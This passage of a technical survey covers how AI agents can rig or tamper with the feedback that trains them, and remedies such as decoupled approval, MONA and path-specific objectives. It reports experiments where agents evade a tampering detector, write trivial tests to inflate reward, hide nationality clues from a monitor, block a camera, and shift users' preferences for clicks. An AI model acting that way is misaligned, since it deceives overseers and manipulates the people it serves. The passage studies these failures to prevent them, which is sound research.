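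The correction also relies on the agent's predictions of what it will observe, so extra information can make the process riggable again, as *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes.

### Choosing the default policy

A default policy guarantees that the agent can't influence its target, but the target may still be bad. In *Reward function learning: the learning process*, another forum post, Armstrong describes a robot that can ask an adult or an infant which chore to do, and the infant answers at random. "Do what the infant would say" and "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" are both uninfluenceable targets.

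Doing nothing, which seems the safest default, works only if people would have given the relevant feedback anyway. The parents in the gridworld speak only when the agent enters their square. If the default policy is to ask nobody, the agent keeps an even mixture of R_B and R_D in every environment and always goes straight for the money, as the current-reward agent did.

A default policy of asking more questions would reveal more. The policy could be one that nobody would allow in reality, because the agent only has to imagine it. Armstrong considers a default of taking people apart to see what they prefer. He argues that if the resulting preferences were clearly against this process, the agent would leave people intact and try to deduce what the process would have found. This is only reassuring if a process that destroys people would still reveal their preferences correctly. A designer would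 do better to choose a default policy whose results people would endorse if they saw it carried out, such as a neutral conversation.

The condition "if nobody had switched the agent on" also needs a careful definition. In *Simplified explanation of stratification*, Armstrong suggests that the default could be some outside cause that prevents the AI from starting, so that the AI doesn't have to reason about making different choices itself. But in a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Paul Christiano warns that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs.

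For example, suppose that a loose wire stops the agent from starting once in a million times, and a fire in the building does so once in 100,000. An agent that asks what people write *given that* it didn't start will conclude that there was probably a fire, with a probability of 10/11. It will then base its goal on what people write during an evacuation. The twin network avoids this mistake by changing the agent's actions and leaving everything else as it was, so imagining that the agent didn't start doesn't make a fire more likely.

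### Corrections that the agent provokes

Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may ignore a real correction if the person wouldn't have made it under the default policy. This is the remedy's most serious drawback for online learning, because many corrections are reactions to what the agent has done.

Suppose that the delivery robot's default policy is to stay parked and let the user state their wishes. Under that policy, the user would have said "deliver to the office". The working robot delivers to the office but leaves the parcels in front of a fire exit, and the user tells it to stop. If the robot had stayed parked, the user would have had no reason to complain. The robot can treat the complaint as evidence about what the user would have said, but the user would still have said "deliver to the office", so the robot keeps blocking the exit.

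Armstrong raises the same problem for stratification. If people rewrite the paper for reasons unrelated to the AI, the AI accepts the new version, because they would have rewritten it anyway. But if they rewrite it because they have seen the AI behave badly, the AI keeps following the original.

A better default policy would help with some of these cases. It might describe possible deliveries to the user and ask about each one, but it would ask about a delivery to the fire exit only if somebody had thought to include it.

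The designer wants the agent to count corrections when people have learned something from its behaviour and to ignore them when it has manipulated people. Armstrong doubts that a causal graph alone can show the difference, because the agent's actions change people's minds in both cases.

One commenter on his post proposes counting an AI's action as helpful if it makes a person confident sooner of the view they would eventually have reached without the AI's interference. This test would permit explanations and forbid persuading the person of something else. It would also forbid an argument that improved on the view the person would have reached alone, and the commenter isn't sure whether an AI should be free to offer one. The test restricts only the AI's influence, not anyone else's.

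### Changing the learning process during a run

People may also want to change how the agent learns, for instance by replacing a badly chosen default policy. Armstrong and colleagues concede that this conflicts with unriggability.

Suppose the mother's answer counts at first, but the family can switch to the father's during the run. The mother would say "doctor", worth 1 to the agent, and the father would say "banker", worth 10. The family has a 10% chance of switching if the agent behaves normally, and a 60% chance if it keeps bringing up the mother's past mistakes. The agent's expected reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 if it behaves normally, and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 if it undermines the mother.

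The designer could apply the counterfactual construction again and count only the changes the family would have made under the default policy. The agent would then gain nothing by undermining the mother. But it would also ignore any change that its real behaviour prompted, so the fire-exit problem would return at a higher level.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise that combines this remedy with current-reward planning. The agent plans for what it will learn through its current learning process, but ignores the possibility that people will change that process. If they change it, the agent uses the new version from then on. In the example, this agent would score every plan by the mother's answer, so it would have no reason to undermine her, and the family could still make the father's answer count.

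If the learning process causes trouble, people can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent then becomes a current-reward agent that ignores future changes, and people can correct it directly.

Under this compromise, the agent is still indifferent to changes to its learning process, so it has no reason to ask for them or to keep the means of making them in working order. This is a smaller problem than the current-reward agent had, since that agent placed no value on any learning about its reward function. The delivery robot would still wait for an ordinary button press, and would neglect only the rarer repairs to how it interprets presses.

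In *Reward function learning: the learning process*, Armstrong also suggests that a little rigging may be worth accepting in exchange for other benefits, and he recommends research on measuring and controlling it. In the example of the two parents, undermining the mother gains the agent 4.5 points. If the family could switch only between careers worth 1 and 1.2, the same behaviour would gain the agent just 0.1, and a small penalty for criticising the mother would be enough to prevent the behaviour.

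## Remedy: keeping feedback out of what the agent optimises

The remedies so far give a planning agent a goal it can't advance by influencing people. They do less to stop the training process from selecting for such influence. Designers can also change the training itself by collecting all the feedback before optimisation starts, asking people about actions other than the one the agent takes, not crediting actions with later rewards, or leaving out any reward the agent earns by changing people.

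### Freezing the reward function

If designers finish learning the reward function and freeze it before the agent starts optimising, the agent cannot change it by influencing people's feedback. The delivery robot could still enlarge its "home" button, but the extra presses would not affect its reward function.

In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that agents performed poorly when all comparisons were collected at the start of training, instead of throughout it as usual. In Pong, a video game where two players hit a ball back and forth, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

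The early clips showed only what an untrained agent does, so the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the agent moved into situations that the clips had never covered. Human error can't explain this failure, because in these tests a program made the comparisons using the game's true score.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports the same pattern across a set of video games. Agents persistently exploited mistakes in the learned reward function only when the feedback was frozen, which the paper presents as evidence that live feedback prevents such exploits. But an agent playing an Atari game has almost no way to influence the people who judge it, so these experiments measure the harm from freezing the feedback much better than the risk of continuing to learn.

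A fixed reward model can still be exploited. In more recent work on chatbots, Shapira and colleagues tested frozen public reward models and found that selecting replies by the models' scores increased sycophancy on some questions.

A frozen reward function can work well if the data covers the right situations. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) starts from existing recordings of behaviour and chooses which clips to ask people about. It then trains an agent on the same recordings, without letting it act in the environment. Some agents learned tasks that no recording explicitly showed. The researchers picked test tasks that suited reward learning, so the results don't show how often this staged approach will succeed.

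In practice, a company would probably freeze the reward function, release the system, collect new feedback and train again. This protects the reward function only within each round. The chatbot that learned to single out vulnerable users was also fixed while it talked to them, but it became manipulative because the ratings from each round shaped the next version.

### Asking about a different action

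*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) keeps human feedback but separates it from the action that might corrupt it. The feedback is a person's approval score for an action's overall desirability, including its long-term effects. Because the score already covers those effects, the agent favours the action with the highest score and doesn't add up later scores.

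If a person scored every proposed action before the agent took it, no action could corrupt its own score. But the agent would have to wait for an answer before every move. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one of them and asks for feedback on the other, the query k. Training then updates the policy as follows:

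w_new = w + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here, w is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy π, s is the current state, α sets the size of the step, and d is the feedback that arrives, corrupted or not. The last term is the direction in which to change w to make k more probable. Good feedback therefore makes the agent more likely to choose k in that state. The action the agent actually took affects the update only by corrupting d.

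One of the paper's examples has two actions. The desired action has a true approval of 1. The corrupting action has a true approval of 0, but taking it adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives on that turn. If the policy chooses each action half of the time, the average feedback is:

| What the feedback is about | Desired action | Corrupting action |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent took | 1 | 10 |
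| An independently drawn action | 6 | 5 |

When feedback is about the action taken, only the corrupting action receives the extra 10. With decoupling, the agent takes the corrupting action on half the turns, whichever action the query is about, so both averages rise by 5. The desired action stays ahead by 1, the true difference.

The general proof splits the average update into two parts:

average of [true approval of k × ∇ log π(k | s)] + average corruption × average of ∇ log π(k | s)

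The split is valid because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last average is always zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase in some is matched by an equal decrease in others. The corruption therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback. Individual scores are still noisy. In the example, feedback on the desired action is sometimes 1 and sometimes 11.

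Q-learning needs a further correction because it keeps a running estimate for each action. Suppose the agent takes the corrupting action 90% of the time in one period and 10% in another of equal length. Its queries follow the same policy, so most queries about the corrupting action come in the period when feedback is inflated. Over both periods, the average feedback is 8.2 for the corrupting action and 2.8 for the desired one.

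Uesato and colleagues fix this by giving more weight to feedback on actions that the agent rarely asks about, which in this case restores the averages to 5 and 6. They ran the two-action example 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the agent favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction, and in none without decoupling.

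#### Results in REALab

The main experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback score, so an agent can change its score by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor, and the episode ends when it takes the large apple.

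A neural network trained on the true rewards stood in for the human and scored each query, with no deliberate penalty for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
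| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

(A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, as in the update rule above.)

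The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a rough measure of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better of the two decoupled agents matched that rate. However, most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval and ignoring later scores, rather than from decoupling. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered with the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them.

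Detecting tampering was much less successful. The researchers trained a detector that ended an episode when the estimated probability of tampering rose above 50%. It caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent that had never encountered it. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

*REALab* (2020), the paper that introduced this test world, acknowledges that its blocks are less involved in the task than people are in real life, which makes tampering less likely. An agent collecting apples can often avoid the blocks. The results on approval without decoupling may therefore understate the risk for an assistant that constantly interacts with the source of its feedback.

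#### When corruption favours one action

The proof assumes that corruption shifts all feedback by the same amount, whichever action the query is about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about those actions.

In the two-action example, suppose taking the corrupting action adds 10 to the feedback only when the query is also about that action. If the agent takes it with probability p, feedback on the corrupting action averages 10p, while feedback on the desired action averages 1. The desired action gets higher average feedback only when p is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work when such corrupting actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

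Influence over people often affects their feedback on some actions more than others. A chatbot that persuades someone that a drug is harmless will improve that person's opinion of advice to take the drug, but probably not of the chatbot's restaurant tips. Decoupling works better when a sensor is faulty or when a user's mood raises all their ratings equally.

People also have to judge actions whose results they will never see, and they must know the environment well enough to judge accurately. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than anyone could score by hand. Decoupling does not carry over directly to textbook IRL, where the agent learns from people's own actions and there is no separate action for them to score.

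### Removing credit for later rewards

Much of the benefit in REALab came from agents that didn't work towards later scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this idea on language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method changes what training maximises at each step:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the reward for this step plus the expected total of all later rewards.
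- MONA maximises the reward for this step plus an overseer's approval of it.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later steps still earn rewards, but training no longer credits those rewards to the earlier actions that led to them. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent can have a reason to control the present state, reward and approval, but nothing after them.

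The delivery robot would then gain nothing today from the extra "home" presses that a larger button will bring tomorrow. It would enlarge the button only if the overseer thought this was a good idea. It could still learn to ask useful questions, because the overseer can approve of waiting for a press when they know it would help the robot choose correctly. However, the robot would still have a reason to make its present action look better than it is.

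#### Three tests

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, meaning an unwanted strategy that earns a high total reward only because at least two of its steps work together. Each test compared MONA with ordinary training on the same feedback. The first two tests had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model Google has since replaced.

In the coding test, the model first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial test cases, usually the same one repeated ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower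 than the ordinary agent's, but its programs did better on a separate set of good test cases.

In the loan test, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention or hint of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

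The MONA agent reached about 0.4, and the ordinary agent exceeded this although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The ordinary agent had learned to hide clues to nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by stressing what was missing from an English applicant's file. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

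However, in one experiment the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it. The researchers think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but it is weak evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding.

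The third test was a gridworld in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should score only once. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. In a further test, training with MONA corrected an agent that had started out always blocking the camera, so the method's success doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the trick.

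Ordinary training doesn't always find such strategies. In an auction test that the researchers left out of their main results, two bidders could have profited by taking turns to win at very low prices. The bidders tried several ways of signalling to each other but never settled on one, so the test couldn't show whether MONA helps.

#### Approval that depends on results

Overseers would find it easier to judge a step if they could see how it turned out, but the loan test shows the danger of this. When the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision that a separate, frozen model then made from it, the summaries again contained hidden information about nationality. The frozen model responded to the tone of the summary, and the agent learned to use this.

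Basing approval on a forecast can reintroduce the problem, even if the forecast is good. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who sets the approval by consulting a prediction market, where people bet on how well the agent will score. Traders who spot the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why the predicted score is high.

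This remedy conflicts with Kongsilp's suggestion that systems should learn from what users do later, which would give a system credit for influencing that behaviour. Whether the extra information is worth the risk depends on the system. A small model that mostly fails through incompetence probably needs information about outcomes, while a capable model that can plan around its users has more ways to abuse that information.

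#### What MONA gives up

MONA will normally earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because the agent gives up any strategy whose value the overseer can't see, including good ones. The researchers' example is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts later recognised the move as brilliant, but they first thought it was a blunder, so an agent trained on their approval would have had no reason to play it.

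The MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the reward the expert could expect to earn from the next state onwards. In the gridworld, inaccurate approval made the agent less likely to finish the task. Letting it optimise reward over a few more steps helped, but with too many steps it went back to blocking the camera. Nobody would know in advance how many steps are safe for a task whose exploits are unknown.

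MONA also can't prevent one-step exploits. The coding agent could still write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because flattering a user takes only one reply. Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will disappear, as Krueger and colleagues found with short-sighted agents. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. They consider it unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, for which they recommend better monitoring.

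### Leaving out reward gained by changing the person

MONA withholds credit for every delayed effect, including harmless ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes withholding it only for effects that pass through parts of the world the designer has named. The paper calls these parts, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" because it is hard to write a reward for the state they should be in, and deliberate influence over them can easily do harm.

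In their simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10.

The designer now labels the person's position as delicate, so the agent scores each plan as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. The short way then has no value, even if the agent pushes the person off the path, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to what has already happened.

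In general, the score of an action is

expected total reward, if the agent takes the action but the delicate parts develop as they would have under a default action

The designer can estimate how the delicate parts develop by simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how they usually change, or assuming that they stay as they are.

Several remedies are special cases of a general form, which treats something as delicate and specifies a default for it. Current-reward planning treats the reward function as delicate and holds it fixed. Learning what people would have said uses a default policy instead. Decoupled approval treats the mechanism that delivers the feedback as delicate, and its default is a second draw from the agent's own policy. The general form also covers things that are neither reward functions nor feedback, such as a reader's interests.

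The score is hard to compute. Suppose a robot leaves a parcel in the hall, and the parcel both pleases the user and changes what the user will ask for next. To score the delivery, the robot has to count the user's pleasure as though the parcel were there and the user's next request as though it weren't. No experiment can produce both conditions at once, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions about how the world works.

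#### Naming what the agent must not use

The protection covers only what the designer has listed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on the toy news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' study. They listed users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they considered it acceptable for a recommender to build loyalty through good service. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' interests, while loyalty shifted as much as before. They did this without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time.

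That was the intended result, but an omission would have the same effect. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot protects the user's wishes but overlooks their tiredness. If tired users agree to anything, the robot still gains by calling at midnight.

Listing too much as delicate is also a problem. If everything the user believes is delicate, the robot gets no credit for telling the user that the office is closed, because the benefit comes through a change in the user's beliefs. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which kinds of influence count as helping the user. This is awkward for online learning in the same way as having to settle the details of an unriggable process in advance.

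Even a complete list of the delicate parts removes only the agent's incentive to change them. In the recommender test, users' interests still drifted, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. A recommender that chose articles at random also caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more by showing people the same topics repeatedly. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate parts are "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that earlier remedies had relied on the same assumption without acknowledging it. That assumption fails, for example, if the articles a reader finds most interesting would also radicalise them, because an agent with no incentive to change the reader would still recommend those articles.

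## Human preferences that change under the agent's influence

A reader radicalised by a recommender may sincerely want more of the same articles. Continuing to supply them satisfies the reader's current preferences but violates their original ones. Remedies that treat the true reward as a hidden fact can't resolve this conflict, because they assume each person has one unchanging reward function.

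An agent that makes this assumption can mistake a preference it caused for one the person already had. Suppose a video recommender thinks it equally likely that a user, Bob, likes or dislikes conspiracy theories, and interprets his choices with the Boltzmann model and β = 2. Bob skips the first two conspiracy videos, so the recommender becomes 98% sure that he dislikes them. It still shows him a few more, which gradually win him over, and he watches the next four to the end. The recommender is now 98% sure that he likes them. Its model doesn't allow tastes to change, so it concludes that he liked conspiracy theories all along and skipped the first two videos by mistake.

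### One person, several reward functions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption of fixed preferences. Their dynamic-reward model is a Markov decision process with an extra variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state. This covers whatever affects how the person judges the agent's behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model differs from an ordinary one in two ways:

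- An action can change the person as well as the world. The probability of what happens next has the form P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), where s is the state of the world, a is the action, and the primes mark the values one step later.
- Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). It scores every possible step, including steps at which the person would be in some other cognitive state.

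The second feature lets people have preferences about what happens at times when their preferences will be different. For example, a sober person may want a friend to keep their car keys later in the evening, even if they ask for the keys back once they are drunk.

The reward function for a cognitive state is whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer from someone in that state. It can therefore reflect passing moods and false beliefs as well as settled preferences. Carroll and colleagues think separating these would be useful but very hard.

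A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is optimal under all of them, the agent can follow it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which reward functions count.

In the paper's main example, the agent has two options on each step. It can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. Bob's two reward functions score these actions as follows:

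| | Agent shows conspiracy theories | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original reward function | −100 | 10 |
| His reward function as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Under the original reward function, the agent should never show Bob conspiracy theories, even if he has come to believe them, while under the other it should always show them, even if he has stopped believing them. No policy can satisfy both reward functions, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

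### Current preferences or initial ones

A natural rule is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, since he is the one living through it. The agent then maximises

Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

where θt is Bob's cognitive state at time t. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Influencing Bob costs 100 on the first step, while he still has his original preferences, and earns 100 on each of the other H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200. Influence earns more whenever there are at least three steps. Over ten steps, it earns 800 and doing nothing earns 100.

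According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks follow this rule implicitly, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

One might defend the rule by saying that if Bob really minded being influenced, he would have scored the first step much lower. With a score of −10,000, influence wouldn't be worthwhile until the 113th step. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores to make influence worthwhile again, and the two versions of Bob could keep changing their scores in response to each other forever.

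The rule also depends on numbers that people's choices don't reveal. In another of the paper's examples, the person would rather the agent did nothing in both cognitive states:

| | Agent influences the person | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward function | 0 | 5 |
| Reward function after influence | 20 | 25 |

Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. Influencing the person on every step but the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, so the rule favours influencing the person even though both reward functions score doing nothing higher. If we subtract 20 from both scores in the second row, the incentive to influence the person disappears. But the Boltzmann model predicts the same choices either way, since both scores change by the same amount. So an IRL system couldn't learn from those choices whether the person was better off after being influenced.

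Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences stops the agent from raising its score by changing his reward function, but whether this is safer depends on when the designers learn those preferences. If they learn them while Bob still dislikes conspiracy theories, the agent leaves him alone. If they learn them after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps him one, and if he happens to lose interest, it draws him back in against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories as long as the agent keeps him interested in them.

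An agent that serves a person's initial preferences may also have to change that person to satisfy them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. An agent that scores every step by his original ambition keeps encouraging him to write, even after he comes to hate poetry and scores each step at −10 himself. A current-reward agent, which adopts his new preferences as they arise, would also encourage him at first, but would stop once he came to hate poetry.

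### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the reward function that scores each step. The middle column of the table gives the result for Bob if he starts with his original preferences and there are at least three steps.

| Objective: score each step by | What the agent does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's preferences at that step ("real-time reward") | Influences him | Rewards moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
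| The preferences they have at the end ("final reward") | Influences him | Ignores every earlier objection, so it gives the agent a free hand |
| The preferences they had at the start ("initial reward") | Leaves him alone | Can lock preferences in, or make the person miserable later |
| The preferences they would have had at that step if the agent had done nothing ("natural shifts") | Leaves him alone | Can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway, and still turns Derek into a poet |
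| Their preferences at that step, using only policies that leave the course of those preferences unchanged ("constrained real-time") | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Their preferences at that step, ignoring all later steps ("myopic") | Leaves him alone | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the agent less capable |
| One reward function that the designer selects ("privileged") | Depends on the selection | The designer must decide which preferences are right, and pursuing them may still change the person |
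| Every reward function the person could have ("ParetoUD") | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

An agent optimizing the final-reward objective influences Bob even if there is only one step, because Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores that step at 100, while inaction would have earned 10. The child in the career example judged its choices similarly, by the reward function it would end up with. But the child changed what it had learned about its goal, whereas this agent changes Bob's preferences.

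Several other objectives resemble remedies for feedback tampering. Current-reward planning is a version of the initial-reward objective that restarts at every step, and the natural-shifts objective resembles learning what people would have said without the agent's influence. A direct learner privileges one reward function, the person's supposedly true one.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could reach. Among the allowed policies, the agent picks one that no other beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would each prefer their own career, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that not choosing is worst, so the agent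 may encourage either. With Bob, any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse than inaction under his original preferences, so the agent must remain inactive.

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any formula could be right in every case, though a ninth might do better than the first eight. In their example of an AI personal trainer, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. She doesn't want the trainer to nudge her to exercise, but if it does, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudge. The scores are the same as Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy theories". Any rule that considers only the scores and the probabilities must therefore treat both people alike, but many people would want the agent to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

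A designer could distinguish the two cases by describing them in more detail. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle, but they think it will be very hard in practice to elicit and represent everything that matters. Their example shows only that the right answer may depend on facts the model leaves out, not that it is unknowable.

### Longer and shorter planning horizons

Planning more steps ahead affects an agent's incentive to influence people in three ways, strengthening it in some and weakening it in others.

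- A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. An agent that plans for fewer than ten steps can't learn a form of manipulation that takes ten.
- It gives the agent time to recover the cost of influence. With Bob, influence starts 200 points behind and gains 90 per step, so it pays from the third step.
- It can reveal that influence is costly. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust the recommender later. In the paper's example, an agent that replans at every step always chooses clickbait if it looks one step ahead and never does if it looks further.

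Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the second effect under real-time reward, for deterministic worlds with two cognitive states where the agent can move the person from the first to the second but not back. If the agent can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. The person's initial objections reduce the agent's total reward by only a fixed amount, while the gain keeps growing with the horizon.

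The effects can also combine. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing yields a reward of 1 per step. Influence yields −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and inaction is better for shorter and longer ones. A designer who shortens the horizon to prevent the recommender from cultivating addiction may bring back clickbait, and lengthening it to prevent clickbait may bring back addiction.

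Designers may not know what horizon a system has. Suppose a recommender picks each video to maximise the predicted length of the user's whole session, and the company regularly retrains the predictor on data from the latest version. The recommender chooses only one video at a time, but the prediction includes everything that usually follows that video. Repeatedly choosing the video with the highest prediction and retraining the predictor is a standard way to find the best long-term policy. Carroll and colleagues prove that the process converges on that policy if the predictions are accurate enough. They add that real platforms are messier, because users change and accurate predictions are difficult. Short-horizon methods such as MONA therefore have to keep measured outcomes out of their feedback. MONA's overseer may forecast how useful a step will be later, but a predictor trained on the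 sessions that followed would restore the long-term incentive.

### Why adding preferences to the state isn't enough

A reinforcement learning researcher may see a routine solution to this problem. If the reward depends on the person's cognitive state θ, the designer can include θ in the state of the world and write a single reward function that takes it into account. That function never changes, so ordinary methods apply.

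Even with an enlarged state, the designer still has to choose the rewards. When the agent turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, θ changes from his original state to his new one. The reward for that step is −100 if the designer uses his original state and 100 if the designer uses his new one. The obvious choice, using the state Bob is in when the agent acts, reproduces the real-time objective and its problems. Carroll and colleagues show that if the state records the whole history, a designer can express any of their objectives by giving no reward until the end and then a reward equal to the objective's total. Enlarging the state therefore gives the designer no reason to prefer one objective over another.

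### Simulated recommenders

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested these incentives on simulated recommenders before the dynamic-reward model existed, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's taste as an angle and started a group of users near 130°. The users chose items using a version of the Boltzmann formula. Their choices were more predictable when their tastes were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The users also tended to drift towards tastes that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy.

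The study compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. It then trained both again with a changed objective. This gave equal weight to engagement under the user's current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that showed random items. The average totals over 1,000 simulated interactions were:

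| How the study scored the chosen items | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, changed objective | Long-term, changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By tastes developed with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users with their original tastes would have given its choices a slightly negative value. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. With the changed objective, the long-term recommender lost about 30% of its engagement but scored much better on the other two measures.

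A real company can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 recorded interactions of ten steps each, and checked it on another 2,500. Recommenders trained on the network's simulated users ranked in the same order as before. But the network overestimated the manipulative recommender's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when it was actually 3.36. A company could have used these estimates to choose the better recommender, but not to judge how bad the worse one was.

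Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used a simpler simulation of political news. On each of 30 turns, a recommender picked an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earned a reward if the user clicked. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on other articles 10% of the time. Showing users articles from the opposite side made them gradually more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this effect loosely on studies of polarisation on social media.

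A recommender trained by Q-learning learned to exploit its influence on users' preferences. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their views. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles. They rarely clicked on these, but seeing them increased their appetite for left-wing articles, which the recommender then exploited. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this kind of strategy with every user except the centrist, across 10,000 test sessions per user.

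A rough calculation shows why the strategy yields more clicks. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles yields an average of 0.4 × 30 = 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the click rate to its limit of 0.75, the recommender would average 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

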